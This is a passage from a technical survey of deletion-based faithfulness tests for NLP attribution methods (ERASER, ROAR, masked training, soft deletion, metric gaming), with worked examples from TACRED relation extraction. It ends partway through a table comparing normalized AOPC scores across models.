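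### Rationales of different lengths

As the last row of the table shows, a rationale that contains every context word gets the best possible sufficiency and usually a high comprehensiveness. The comparison is fair only if all methods mark the same number of words. DeYoung and colleagues first suggest using the average length of the human rationales in each dataset, but any single length is somewhat arbitrary. They therefore also average over several lengths:

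averaged comprehensiveness = 1/(B + 1) × Σ from k = 0 to B of [ m(x) − m(x without r(k)) ]

B is the number of lengths, and r(k) contains the highest-scoring tokens up to the k-th length. ERASER uses the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, and no tokens are removed at k = 0. Averaged sufficiency uses the same formula, with m(r(k)) in place of m(x without r(k)). DeYoung and colleagues call these scores the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC.

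In the short example, the average covers removing no words, one word and two words. A method that ranks "born" first has an averaged comprehensiveness of (0 + 0.60 + 0.80)/3 = 0.47, and one that ranks "in" first has (0 + 0.10 + 0.80)/3 = 0.30. With one word removed, the two methods' scores differ by 0.50, but their averages differ by only 0.17 because the first and last terms are the same for every ranking. Averaging avoids an arbitrary choice of how many words to remove, but it can give a poor ranking a score close to that of a good one.

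The percentages also need to suit the length of the text. In a TACRED sentence of 36 words, 1% is less than one word and 5% is about two. ERASER's percentages make more sense for its longest articles, which have thousands of tokens.

Scores are hard to interpret without a baseline, so DeYoung and colleagues also report results for random importance scores. On e-SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, LIME had an averaged comprehensiveness of 0.437, compared with 0.081 for random scores. On the clinical-trial articles, LIME had 0.006 and random scores had −0.001, but the model there had an F1 of only 0.429, so it may not have had consistent reasons for LIME to find. Attention weights did worse than random scores on e-SNLI, with a sufficiency of 0.583 compared with 0.487 (lower is better).

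Deletions can also be scored in other ways. One is to compute the leave-one-out score of every word and measure its correlation with the explanation's scores, although leave-one-out itself would then get a perfect result by definition. Another is to delete words in order of importance and count how many it takes to change the prediction. DeYoung and colleagues point out that both methods require many more runs of the model. The second also depends on the competing labels. With "born" removed, *per:city_of_birth* still has a probability of 0.30, which may still be the highest among 42 labels. Atanasova and colleagues instead delete progressively more words, track the model's F1 on the whole test set, and measure the area under the resulting curve.

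### The main comparison on text classification

Atanasova and colleagues made the most thorough early comparison of attribution methods for text. They used e-SNLI, the Movie Reviews dataset and a set of tweets labelled by sentiment. The reviews average 835 tokens, while the other two datasets have 20 to 27 tokens per text. On each dataset they trained a convolutional network, an LSTM (an older type of network that reads text in order) and BERT, five times each with different random seeds.

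They tested LIME, a sampled version of Shapley values, occlusion and three gradient methods: saliency, gradient times input and guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network. For each gradient method, they reduced a token's gradient vector to a single score in two ways, by taking its mean or its length.

They scored every method on five properties. The first is agreement with human rationales. The second, confidence indication, is how well a simple regression can predict the model's confidence from the explanation. The third is faithfulness, which they measured by masking from 0% to 100% of the tokens in steps of ten, in order of importance. The fourth, rationale consistency, is whether two copies of a model get more similar explanations for a text when their internal activations are more similar. The fifth, dataset consistency, is the same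 comparison between two texts in one model. The last two rely on the assumption that similar average activations mean similar reasons, which nobody has established.

Atanasova and colleagues rescaled all five properties to a 0 to 1 scale and averaged them for each of the nine combinations of model and dataset. A gradient method that used vector length came first in seven combinations, and LIME came first in the other two. The mean over all nine is 0.74 for gradient times input with vector length, 0.60 for LIME, 0.57 for sampled Shapley values, 0.54 for occlusion and 0.30 for random scores.

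The deletion results for BERT are less uniform. The table gives the area under the F1 curve, so lower is better: a good explanation removes the important words early and F1 falls sooner. (The formula in the paper describes the drop in performance, for which higher would be better, but the researchers treat lower scores as better.)

| Method | e-SNLI | Movie Reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |
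| Gradient times input, vector length | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |
| Saliency, vector length | 38.0 | 49.1 | 39.3 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |
| LIME | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 |
| Occlusion | 55.2 | 69.0 | 52.2 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 56.1 | 65.8 | 53.0 |

On the two datasets of short texts, the best gradient method beats random deletion by about 19 points. On film reviews, the best method is only 0.2 points ahead, with a standard deviation of 9 points across the five copies of the model, and LIME, occlusion and Shapley values are well behind random deletion. A long review may contain so much evidence for its label that the order of deletion hardly matters, but that wouldn't explain why some methods do worse than random. The Shapley and random results on e-SNLI match to two decimal places, as do their standard deviations, so one of them looks like a copying error.

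How each word's gradient values were combined into one score mattered more than which gradient method was used. On e-SNLI, gradient times input was the best method when the values were combined by vector length, but slightly worse than random when they were averaged. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that averaging over many values smooths out the differences between words. That can't be the whole explanation, because plain saliency scored 38.0 on e-SNLI with either rule. Positive and negative values may cancel out when gradient times input is averaged, whereas some software makes saliency values positive before averaging them.

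LIME, occlusion and Shapley values were best at indicating the model's confidence, which is natural because they measure how its probabilities change. They were also slow. For BERT on film reviews, sampled Shapley values took about 4,500 times as much computation as a gradient method.

These results conflict with ERASER's, where LIME had higher comprehensiveness than gradients on both e-SNLI and Movie Reviews. This may be partly because the two teams measured different outputs. Comprehensiveness reflects any fall in the predicted class's probability, which is the quantity LIME approximates, but F1 changes only when the predicted label changes. ERASER also used a different model, with an LSTM on top of BERT.

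### Comparisons on newer models

The 2020 results are now mostly of historical interest, since few people still use convolutional networks or LSTMs to classify text, and BERT is tiny by current standards. More recent studies have not confirmed the ranking. Mersha and colleagues tested six methods on film reviews and tweets with five BERT-type models, from TinyBERT to DeBERTa-xlarge. LIME scored best on several measures, including agreement with human rationales, where it reached 0.97 on the largest model. In Atanasova and colleagues' study, gradient times input agreed with people more than LIME did on both kinds of text, though the two teams computed agreement differently.

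Mersha and colleagues use four measures, none of which is a deletion test of faithfulness. One measure, robustness, is the average change in a word's score after a small change to the text. Attention did best on robustness, with an average change as low as 0.002. But attention weights sum to 1 over the whole text, so in a long review each weight is small and cannot change much. Unless the scores are first put on a common scale, attention has an advantage on this measure regardless of how well it explains the model.

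Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *EvalxNLP*, compared eight methods on the Movie Reviews dataset with XLM-RoBERTa-base, a multilingual relative of BERT. They used soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which remove words only partly. DeepLIFT had the best faithfulness scores overall, and SHAP agreed best with human rationales. In studies of this dataset, LIME, gradient saliency and DeepLIFT have each ranked first for faithfulness, with different models and versions of the test. The EvalxNLP software and ferret can both run such comparisons on other classifiers. Captum, Quantus and Inseq can each do part of this.

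In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) report comprehensiveness and sufficiency for five large language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They study pruning, which removes some of a model's layers to reduce the compute needed to run it, and do not aim to rank explanation methods. They computed LIME and KernelSHAP scores for 200 examples from each of eight datasets and averaged over the top 10% to 50% of tokens. The table gives LIME's results before pruning on BoolQ (yes/no questions) and SST-2 (sentiment in film reviews), with comprehensiveness first and sufficiency second.

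| Model | BoolQ | SST-2 | Accuracy on SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.28 / 0.09 | 0.11 / 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.34 / 0.15 | 0.11 / 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.38 / 0.13 | 0.11 / 0.10 | 0.78 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 0.48 / 0.25 | 0.39 / 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.60 / 0.21 | 0.35 / 0.37 | 0.92 |

With LIME, the Qwen models have higher comprehensiveness, but they also have higher sufficiency, where lower is better. Both scores would rise if these models lost more confidence whenever words were missing, so the higher comprehensiveness doesn't show that LIME explains them best. A random baseline would help to separate better explanations from greater sensitivity to missing words, but the main results don't include one.

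The pruning results show how unstable the scores can be. Removing one attention layer from Llama-3 barely changed its accuracy on BoolQ, from 0.821 to 0.820, but LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 0.38 to 0.09 and its sufficiency rose from 0.13 to 0.35. With four layers removed, both scores were nearly back to their original values. It seems more likely that the scores are sensitive to something other than the quality of the explanation than that removing one layer changed which words the model relied on and removing three more changed it back. One possible factor, which Tropeano and colleagues mention, is that a general fall in confidence tends to lower both measures.

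They also let LIME and KernelSHAP score the tokens of the instruction along with those of the text. The highest-scoring token could therefore be part of the instruction, and deleting it may leave the model without a clear task. This problem is more severe in relation extraction.

### Entities and the default class

The subject and object are part of the question in relation extraction. If a researcher deletes "Baltimore" from the sentence about Irene Morgan Kirkaldy, the model no longer has a pair of entities whose relation it could name. Any fall in probability then shows only that the task has become impossible. An explanation would still score higher on comprehensiveness for marking the entities, even if the model used them only to locate the pair.

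The simplest remedy is to keep both entities in every version of the sentence, as in the worked example, so that the scores measure only the effect of the context. But this test can only indirectly detect a model that decides from the names, because deleting context words won't change its prediction. Replacing a name with another of the same type is a better test for that.

The label *no_relation* causes a different difficulty. It covers most of TACRED, so a model trained on this data may treat it as the default when a sentence lacks clear evidence of a relation. Deleting "born" from "SUBJ-PER was born in OBJ-CITY" removes the evidence for a birth, and the prediction may well become *no_relation*. But deleting "was" and "in" also damages the sentence, and if the model recognises relations by familiar phrases, that could push the prediction towards *no_relation* too. High comprehensiveness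 for a relation therefore supports the explanation only if deleting the same number of random context words has a much smaller effect.

Recording which label gains the lost probability would also help. If deleting "born" moves the prediction from *per:city_of_birth* to a residence relation, the model apparently used the word to distinguish the two. If the probability goes to *no_relation*, the word may have been specific evidence of a birth, or deleting it may just have made the sentence unrecognisable. Comprehensiveness doesn't distinguish these cases because it measures only the drop in the original label's probability.

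When the model predicts *no_relation*, deletion tests often fail for the same reason as attribution scores. In the earlier example, the probability of *no_relation* was 0.97 for the full sentence and 0.95 for the entities alone. An empty rationale therefore has a nearly perfect sufficiency of 0.02, and removing every context word gives a comprehensiveness of only 0.02. Almost any explanation would get these scores. They can still work when a particular word rules out a relation. In "SUBJ-PER was not born in OBJ-CITY", deleting "not" could change the prediction to *per:city_of_birth*, so an explanation that highlights "not" would correctly get a high comprehensiveness score.

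Averages over all of TACRED are therefore hard to interpret. If a method has a mean comprehensiveness of 0.50 on predicted relations and 0.01 on *no_relation* predictions, and four fifths of the predictions are *no_relation*, its overall score is only 0.11. Researchers should report the two groups separately.

Evaluators need to measure how strongly a given model defaults to *no_relation*. The DocRED models mostly kept their predictions without the evidence words, but they could still rely on the entities' names. A model trained on masked entities would have less information to rely on.

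### LIME on SemEval-2010 Task 8

*Evaluating LIME-based explanations of Relation Extraction models* (Beham, 2024), a master's thesis at TU Wien, is an unusually detailed deletion study of relation extraction. It uses SemEval-2010 Task 8, a dataset of 10,717 sentences that average 19 words. Each sentence has two marked nouns and a label, which is either one of nine relations, such as *Cause-Effect* or *Entity-Destination*, or *Other*.

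Standard LIME is unsuitable for this task because it deletes words without regard to which ones are the entities, the two nouns whose relation the model is supposed to name. For each copy of a sentence, it picks a random number between 1 and the length of the sentence and deletes that many words. In a sentence of 19 different words, only about 30% of the copies keep both entities, so roughly 3,500 of LIME's default 5,000 copies lack at least one. Some models can't process these copies because they require the entities' positions as input.

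Beham solves this with a small change to the software. The user passes the two entities to LIME as exceptions, the number of deletions is capped at the sentence length minus two, and the entities' entries in the table of deletions stay at 1. Every copy then contains both entities. As a side effect, LIME can no longer score the entities, because a regression cannot estimate the effect of something that never varies.

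Beham applied the modified LIME to two models. AGGCN, a neural network that uses the grammatical links between words, had an F1 of 0.85. Naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier that treats each word as independent evidence, had an F1 of 0.50. Each damaged copy had to go through a parser before AGGCN could use it, so deleting a word removes it from AGGCN's input and can also change the parser's analysis of the remaining words.

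One of the thesis's examples is "Ten million quake survivors moved into makeshift houses", where the entities are "survivors" and "houses". LIME marked "million", "quake", "moved" and "makeshift". The comprehensiveness test runs the model on "Ten survivors into houses", and the sufficiency test on "million quake survivors moved makeshift houses". A person would probably choose "moved into" as the reason for *Entity-Destination*, but the comprehensiveness test deletes only "moved" from that phrase.

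ERASER's percentages would often have selected the same one or two words in such short sentences, so Beham averaged over the top 20%, 50%, 70% and 90% of words instead. The table gives the results for 100 test sentences, with randomly chosen words as the baseline.

| Model and rationale | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| AGGCN, LIME | 0.367 | 0.047 |
| AGGCN, random words | 0.222 | 0.148 |
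| Naive Bayes, LIME | 0.377 | 0.063 |
| Naive Bayes, random words | 0.257 | 0.188 |

LIME beats random deletion on both measures for both models, so it does find words that affect their predictions. But random deletion already achieves 61% of LIME's comprehensiveness for AGGCN and 68% for Naive Bayes, largely because the test removes so much of each sentence. Removing 90% of the words has a similar effect whichever words they are. ERASER never removes more than half of a text, so it doesn't mean much that LIME's scores here are higher than its average of 0.186 there, which Beham takes as a good sign.

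The thesis doesn't show whether predictions change to *Other* when words are missing, but Naive Bayes clearly defaults to that label on complete sentences. Its reported precision of 0.245 and recall of 0.595 on *Other* imply that it predicted the label for about 1,100 of the 2,717 test sentences, although only 454 had it. *Other* makes up 17% of the examples in this dataset, a smaller share than *no_relation* has in TACRED, so the effect could be larger in TACRED.

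#### Stability

Beham also tested whether LIME's explanations stay the same when they should. One experiment varied the number of damaged copies from 500 to 10,000, using two random seeds and ten sentences per model. Beham compared the explanations using rank-biased overlap, which measures the similarity of two ranked lists, gives more weight to the top, and runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The mean overlap with explanations made from the default 5,000 copies was 0.70 for AGGCN and 0.73 for Naive Bayes. Beham considers this stable, though two explanations of the same prediction could still differ noticeably.

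The other experiment took 100 sentences per model and replaced up to five words in each with supposed synonyms, leaving entities and the words in LIME's rationale unchanged. An explanation counted as unstable if its overlap with the original explanation fell below 0.5. This happened for 32% of the sentences with AGGCN and 27% with Naive Bayes.

The remaining 30% may not be due to LIME. In one example, replacing "a" with "another" and "without" with "unless" changes the meaning and breaks the grammar. A model may respond to such changes, in which case a faithful explanation should change too. Separating the two causes would require checking whether the model's probabilities also changed.

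#### Running time and limits

Explaining one AGGCN prediction with 5,000 copies took about 30 minutes, so Beham reduced the number to 2,000 for the deletion tests. Each of the four AGGCN results in the table still took about 80 hours (320 in total), compared with about a minute each for Naive Bayes. Much of this time was avoidable, because the procedure ran LIME again on every shortened sentence just to get the model's probability, which takes a single run of the model. At 12 minutes per explanation, explaining each of the 100 sentences once would have taken about 20 hours, and all four tests could have used the same explanations.

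The thesis also tested SP-LIME, an extension of LIME that selects a few explanations to represent a model's overall behaviour. Of the ten it chose for Naive Bayes, seven were for *Other* and so reveal little about how the model recognises the nine relations. The other three were more informative, with "cause" and "caused" as the top words for *Cause-Effect* and "bottle" for *Content-Container*. "Bottle" was one of the two entities in its sentence, so this part presumably ran without the protection for entities.

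Beham concludes that LIME gives faithful rationales for relation extraction under these conditions, but the evidence supports the weaker claim that LIME selects words better than random choice does. LIME was the only explanation method in the study, so it's unclear whether gradients or leave-one-out would have done as well in a fraction of the time. LIME also selects words by deleting them and measuring how the probability changes, which gives it an advantage on tests that do the same. The study never compares the modified LIME with the standard version, although this was possible with Naive Bayes, which can process sentences without their entities. The argument for protecting the entities is convincing, but it's still unknown how much protecting them improves the explanations.

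## Why deletion tests can mislead, and attempts to repair them

When Beham tested LIME's explanation of the sentence about quake survivors, the relation model had to classify "Ten survivors into houses". The training data contains nothing like this, and the model might lose confidence in any sentence so badly damaged. Critics of comprehensiveness and sufficiency also say that researchers can raise both scores without improving the explanations, and that the same score can mean different things for different models.

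### Inputs the model never learned to handle

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues replaced a random 90% of each photograph's pixels with the average colour, which cut a trained network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on equally damaged photographs reached 63.53%. The damaged photographs still held most of the information, but the first network had never learned to use it in this form.

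The same team built a small artificial dataset to show how this can distort a test of explanations. It had 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They took the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features first, and removed features in that order. Accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. But when they retrained the model after each removal, accuracy held steady until all 12 useless features were gone.

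Hooker and colleagues conclude that without retraining, researchers cannot tell whether a drop comes from lost information or from unfamiliar input. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, find this argument too weak. They say the cause of the drop is clear for a single trained model, because the researcher removed some words and the output changed. The question of what the model would have done if the damaged input had been familiar is about a different model.

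Hase and colleagues' own objection is that readers expect a word's score to reflect what the model learned from its training data. On inputs unlike that data, the output depends heavily on other things, such as the network's random initial weights. They imagine a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the word leaves only the mask token, which the model never saw during this training, yet every importance score depends on the model's output for that token.

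The same could happen with "SUBJ-PER born in OBJ-CITY". Suppose two copies of a relation model differ only in their random seed, and both give *per:city_of_birth* a probability of 0.90. Without "born", one copy gives 0.30 and the other 0.70. The word's comprehensiveness is 0.60 for one and 0.20 for the other, even if both use "born" the same way when given complete sentences. The scores may correctly describe how each copy handles fragments, but someone who runs the model on news articles wants to know how it handles sentences.

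Models can also be too confident on strange inputs. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) introduced input reduction, the word-removal method that Klöser and colleagues later tried on relation extraction. Models kept their predictions on the shortened texts, while people were less accurate on them than on the originals. The researchers attribute the models' behavior to overconfidence and oversensitivity to small changes.

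A few words left over after deletion can get an excellent sufficiency score even if they look like nonsense to a person. The score may be deserved, because a model that relies on a shortcut could need only those words. But if the model is overconfident on short, odd inputs in general, many other remnants would score just as well, and the score wouldn't show which words mattered in the full text.

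### Filling the gap differently

The simplest repair is to remove words in a way that disrupts the model less. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of doing this, using ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on SST-2 and SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and used accuracy to judge how familiar the damaged texts were to the model.

The two best ways to remove a word were replacing it with the mask token and leaving it in place but stopping the network from attending to it. Setting the word's embedding to zero was up to 10.45 points worse than using the mask token for BERT on SST-2. Cutting the word out was up to 4.72 points worse than blocking attention for RoBERTa on the same data. Even with the two best methods, the models were much less accurate on text with words removed than models that had trained on such text.

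Another option is to replace the missing words with likely alternatives. A language model proposes ways to fill the gaps, and the researcher averages the classifier's outputs, weighting each filling by its probability:

m(x without r) = Σ over fillings of p(filling given the remaining words) × m(x with that filling)

The advantage of this method is that the classifier only reads complete texts, but in Hase and colleagues' experiment its accuracy was often more than 10 points below that of the best method. If the fillings were perfect and the classifier well calibrated, the average prediction would be the probability of the label given the remaining words, and no method could do better. So the fillings were probably poor, as one would expect when most of the text is missing. The method is also slow, since the classifier has to read many fillings for each deletion.

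Even good fillings could understate how much a model relies on a word that is easy to guess from its context. In "SUBJ-PER was ___ in OBJ-CITY", one of the most likely fillings is "born". Suppose "born" has a probability of 0.5 as a filling, and the model gives *per:city_of_birth* a probability of 0.90 with "born" and 0.06 on average with the other fillings. The average over all fillings is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.48, so "born" has a comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.48 = 0.42. If a simple gap lowered the probability to 0.30, the comprehensiveness would be 0.60. The score with fillings is lower because it measures only how much "born" adds to what the context already suggests, even though the model can rely entirely on "born".

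In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) average their results over three ways of removing words: cutting them out, masking them and blocking attention to them. The results then depend less on any one removal method, although all three may produce inputs unlike the model's training data. They also check whether an explanation method gets the direction of a word's effect right. If the word with the largest score has a positive score, removing it should lower the model's confidence. Most of the nine methods often failed this check, and raw attention weights did worst.

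### Retraining after each deletion

Hooker and colleagues proposed their own repair, ROAR ("remove and retrain"). A researcher uses the explanation method to score the features of every training and test example, removes the highest-scoring ones, trains a new model on what is left, and measures its accuracy on the reduced test set. If accuracy falls further than it does after random removal, the method has found informative features. On three image datasets, many popular methods did no better than random selection.

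ROAR can underrate a faithful explanation when a text repeats its evidence. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." If an explanation marks "great" and the researcher masks it, a new model trained on the masked text can learn to use "liked" instead, so accuracy stays high. The paper proposes Recursive ROAR, which masks the top 10% of tokens, trains a new model, recomputes the scores from that model, and repeats. Once "great" is masked, a faithful method should mark "liked" next. On health records labelled for diabetes, which are long and repetitive, gradient scores beat random masking only under Recursive ROAR.

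They score each explanation by the area between its accuracy curve and the curve for random masking, as a percentage of what that area would be if accuracy dropped immediately to its level with everything masked. A score of 0 means the explanation is no better than random, and 100 means an immediate drop. The table gives some of their results for an LSTM with attention and for RoBERTa. IMDB contains film reviews, and bAbI-3 contains artificial questions that require three sentences to answer.

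| Dataset | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, integrated gradients | RoBERTa, gradient | RoBERTa, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| SNLI | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| bAbI-3 | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

No method was best in every case, so the team concluded that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task. Integrated gradients took about 50 times as much computation as plain gradients and was often worse.

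Retraining solves the problem of strange inputs because each new model learns from texts with the same kind of gaps. But it no longer tests the model that was explained. Suppose a TACRED model relies on "born" for *per:city_of_birth*. If a researcher masks "born" throughout the dataset, a new model may learn to use "native" or "hometown" instead and do almost as well. This would show that the dataset contains other evidence, which the first model may never have used. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the two models differ, and Madsen and colleagues accept that their test evaluates an architecture, not one trained model. Such a test is still useful for choosing a method to use with RoBERTa on a given task, but it can't show whether an explanation of a deployed model is right.

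The masks can also leak the correct label. Recursive ROAR uses explanations for the correct label, so it may mask "bad" in negative reviews but leave it in positive ones. The next model can then learn that a visible "bad" means a positive review. Madsen and colleagues found that RoBERTa's performance on bAbI-3 rose slightly with 60% of the tokens masked. They argue that such leaks can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful. On TACRED, leaks could be severe. "Born" would disappear from sentences labelled with a birth relation and might survive in those labelled *no_relation*, so a new model could treat the word as a sign of no relation.

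Retraining also takes a lot of computing time. With steps of 10% and five random seeds, each method needs about 50 training runs per dataset, and it has to score the whole training set every time. Beham's faster setting took 12 minutes to explain one AGGCN prediction with LIME. At that speed, scoring all of TACRED once would take nearly two and a half years. Retraining is therefore practical for gradients and attention, but hardly for LIME or Shapley values.

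### Training the model to accept gaps

A repair that takes less computation is to train the model on partly masked texts from the start. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) leave half of each training batch intact. For each text in the other half, they pick a masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of the tokens at random. The finished model can handle both complete and masked texts, so researchers can run deletion tests on it without retraining.

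They tried this with RoBERTa on 16 classification datasets and found no loss of accuracy on complete texts, although training took about twice as many passes through the data. With every token masked, ordinary models did worse than always guessing the most common label. Models trained with masks did about as well as that guess, as one would expect for a text with no words.

The team also used a statistical test that compares the network's internal activations on masked test texts with those on randomly masked validation texts. This is sensible because an explanation doesn't choose words at random, so a text without its most important words may still look unusual to the model. Only models trained with masks passed consistently, and passing doesn't prove that the masked texts are familiar to the model.

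On these models, leave-one-out and a search for the most damaging order of masking were the most faithful methods. On SST-2, masking words by their leave-one-out scores lowered performance by 51.6 points more than random masking, averaged over all masking levels, compared with 31.8 points for integrated gradients and 12.2 for gradient length. Some of this lead comes from using signed scores, which separate words that support the label from words that count against it. A method with signed scores can remove only the supporting words and push the model towards the opposite label, but gradient length doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of word. Leave-one-out also benefits because it scores words by masking them, and the test uses masking too.

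Madsen and colleagues say that training with masks makes the explanations themselves more faithful, but they did not test this directly against ordinary models because they consider deletion tests on those models invalid.

Hase and colleagues developed a similar repair called counterfactual training. They add a second copy of each training text with between 50% and 95% of its tokens removed. Accuracy on complete texts fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, while accuracy on texts with tokens removed rose by up to 22.9 points. After this training, the method of removing tokens hardly mattered.

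On BoolQ, Hase and colleagues tried many random sets of words for each text and kept the one with the best comprehensiveness. These best scores averaged 0.56 on ordinary models but only 0.32 on models trained on texts with gaps. They think high scores are easier to reach on ordinary models because some unfamiliar fragments push the probability close to 0 or 1. The retrained models may also have learned to spread their reliance over more words, so the difference may not be entirely an artefact.

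Even the ranking of methods can change when models are trained with gaps. Their comparison included Anchors, which searches for a set of words that almost always preserves the prediction when other words change. On SNLI, Anchors had better sufficiency than LIME on ordinary models (0.12 against 0.20), but worse sufficiency on models trained with gaps (0.31 against 0.27).

For relation extraction, training the model on inputs with masked words seems to be the most promising repair, provided that the entities always stay unmasked. The model learns which labels usually go with the words that remain, so its output for "SUBJ-PER ___ in OBJ-CITY" is an estimate of how likely each relation is, given a person, a city and "in". If masking "born" shifts probability to *no_relation*, the shift is easier to interpret than in an ordinary model, which has not been trained on inputs with gaps.

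However, this repair has to be made before the model goes into use. Someone who wants to explain an existing TACRED model can train a second one on text with gaps, but the second model's explanations may not apply to the first. ROAR has the same problem, although it requires dozens of new models instead of one.

### Removing part of a word

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, keep the original model and damage its input more gently. Instead of removing whole words, they set some of the numbers in each word's embedding to zero. The share depends on the word's attribution score a(i), scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

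chance of keeping each number = 1 − a(i) for comprehensiveness, and a(i) for sufficiency

If "born" has a score of 0.6 and "in" has 0.2, soft comprehensiveness removes about 60% of the embedding for "born" and 20% of the one for "in", so the evaluator doesn't have to decide how many words to delete. The test can also distinguish two methods that select the same words but score them differently, which ordinary comprehensiveness can't do if it removes those words together.

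Zhao and Aletras evaluated the scores by their diagnosticity, the share of cases in which a real attribution method beats random importance scores. Across five methods and four text datasets, soft comprehensiveness reached 0.529, compared with 0.394 for the ordinary version, and soft sufficiency reached 0.462, compared with 0.349. The soft scores improved on the ordinary ones, but chance would give about 0.5, so even they barely separate real methods from random ones. The ordinary scores may be below 0.5 partly because of ties. Zhao and Aletras set comprehensiveness to zero whenever a deletion makes the model more confident, and if both explanations score zero, the real method isn't counted as better.

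Diagnosticity also assumes that the real method is usually more faithful than random scores, which is what the test is supposed to determine. If DeepLIFT explains a model badly, random scores should sometimes do better than DeepLIFT on a good test. DeepLIFT had the highest diagnosticity of the five methods under soft comprehensiveness (0.561) but the second lowest under ordinary comprehensiveness (0.372).

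It also isn't clear that soft deletion gives the model more familiar inputs. A vector with 60% of its numbers missing is not the embedding of any word. Networks like BERT do train with some of their internal numbers set to zero, but only a small share. The result also depends on how the researcher scales the attributions, since doubling every score removes twice as much of the text. Soft deletion takes little compute, but it does not solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs. The soft scores that ranked DeepLIFT first in Dhaini and colleagues' comparison therefore call for as much caution as ordinary deletion scores.

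### Raising the scores without changing the explanations

Even with inputs familiar to the model, deletion tests would be unreliable if someone could raise the scores on purpose. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is easy to do. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

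Their example is the review "I like this movie. The acting is great." A model gives *positive* a probability of 0.7, and the explanation marks "like" and "acting is great". Deleting these words leaves "I this movie. The" and lowers the probability to 0.4. Comprehensiveness is therefore 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3.

Hsia and colleagues then put a wrapper around the model. A second classifier inside it detects whether a text is complete, has lost its explanation, or consists only of the explanation. For complete texts, the wrapper returns the original model's output. When it detects that "I this movie. The" is a positive review without its explanation, it returns 0 for *positive*. Comprehensiveness rises to 0.7 − 0 = 0.7, the highest value possible for this review. When the wrapper receives only the explanation, it returns 1 instead of the original 0.8, so sufficiency improves from −0.1 to −0.3. Both scores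 improve even though the explanation and the prediction for the complete review are unchanged.

The wrapper recognised 99% of complete texts on average. The table shows comprehensiveness on two ERASER datasets, Movie Reviews and MultiRC (reading-comprehension questions).

| Dataset and explanation | Original model | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews, attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Movie Reviews, integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
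| Movie Reviews, LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| MultiRC, LIME | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| MultiRC, random words | 0.10 | 0.75 |

On MultiRC, random words with the wrapper scored more than twice as high as LIME without it. Sufficiency rose less, because the models were often already confident when given only the explanation.

A relation model could behave like Hsia and colleagues' wrapper by accident. Suppose its developers add broken sentences to the training data with the label *no_relation*, to stop it from extracting false facts from badly formatted web pages. Its predictions on ordinary sentences might stay the same, but it would now predict *no_relation* whenever a deletion test removed a few words. Almost any explanation of a predicted relation would then have high comprehensiveness. Comparing the explanation with random deletions of the same length would expose this, because the random deletions would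 score highly too. The comparison would not expose the wrapper, which Hsia and colleagues train separately for each explanation method.

One attempted repair uses a separate classifier, EVAL-X, to judge explanations instead of the model being explained. EVAL-X learns from randomly masked texts, then predicts the label from the explanation alone. Its creators wanted it to catch explanations that merely encode the answer, such as a full stop for *positive* and a comma for *negative*. Hsia and colleagues passed this test with explanations based on word counts. For each review, they took the model's predicted label and picked the ten words most typical of that label in the training data. From these words alone, EVAL-X reached 83.7% accuracy, close enough to the model's 92.5% to pass. The explanations contained no information about how the model had reached its prediction, so this repair fails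 as a test of faithfulness.

Training a model on texts with gaps helps only if the person running the test controls the training. A developer could still add a wrapper afterwards that handles masked texts differently, since a text full of mask tokens is easy to recognise. High deletion scores are therefore weak evidence when the person reporting them had a reason to optimise them.

A search method can optimise the scores directly. When Hase and colleagues let each method run the model about 1,000 times, picking the best of many random word sets beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. Their own search did better still, and on a dataset of clinical trials it found fragments that made the model 0.21 more confident than the full text did. These fragments correctly show which words alone make the model most confident, but they don't fully explain its behaviour on the full text, where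 it was less confident.

### Comparing scores across models

The scores depend on how a model combines its evidence, even if nobody tries to raise them. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with four small formulas whose inputs a, b, c and d are each 1 when present and 0 when removed. Each formula outputs 1 when all four inputs are present. Edin and colleagues remove the inputs one at a time, from most to least important, and average the fall in output over the four steps. The table gives the lowest and highest averages that any order of removal can produce.

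| Model | Output | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2a + 0.3b + 0.1c + 0.4d | 0.50 | 0.75 |
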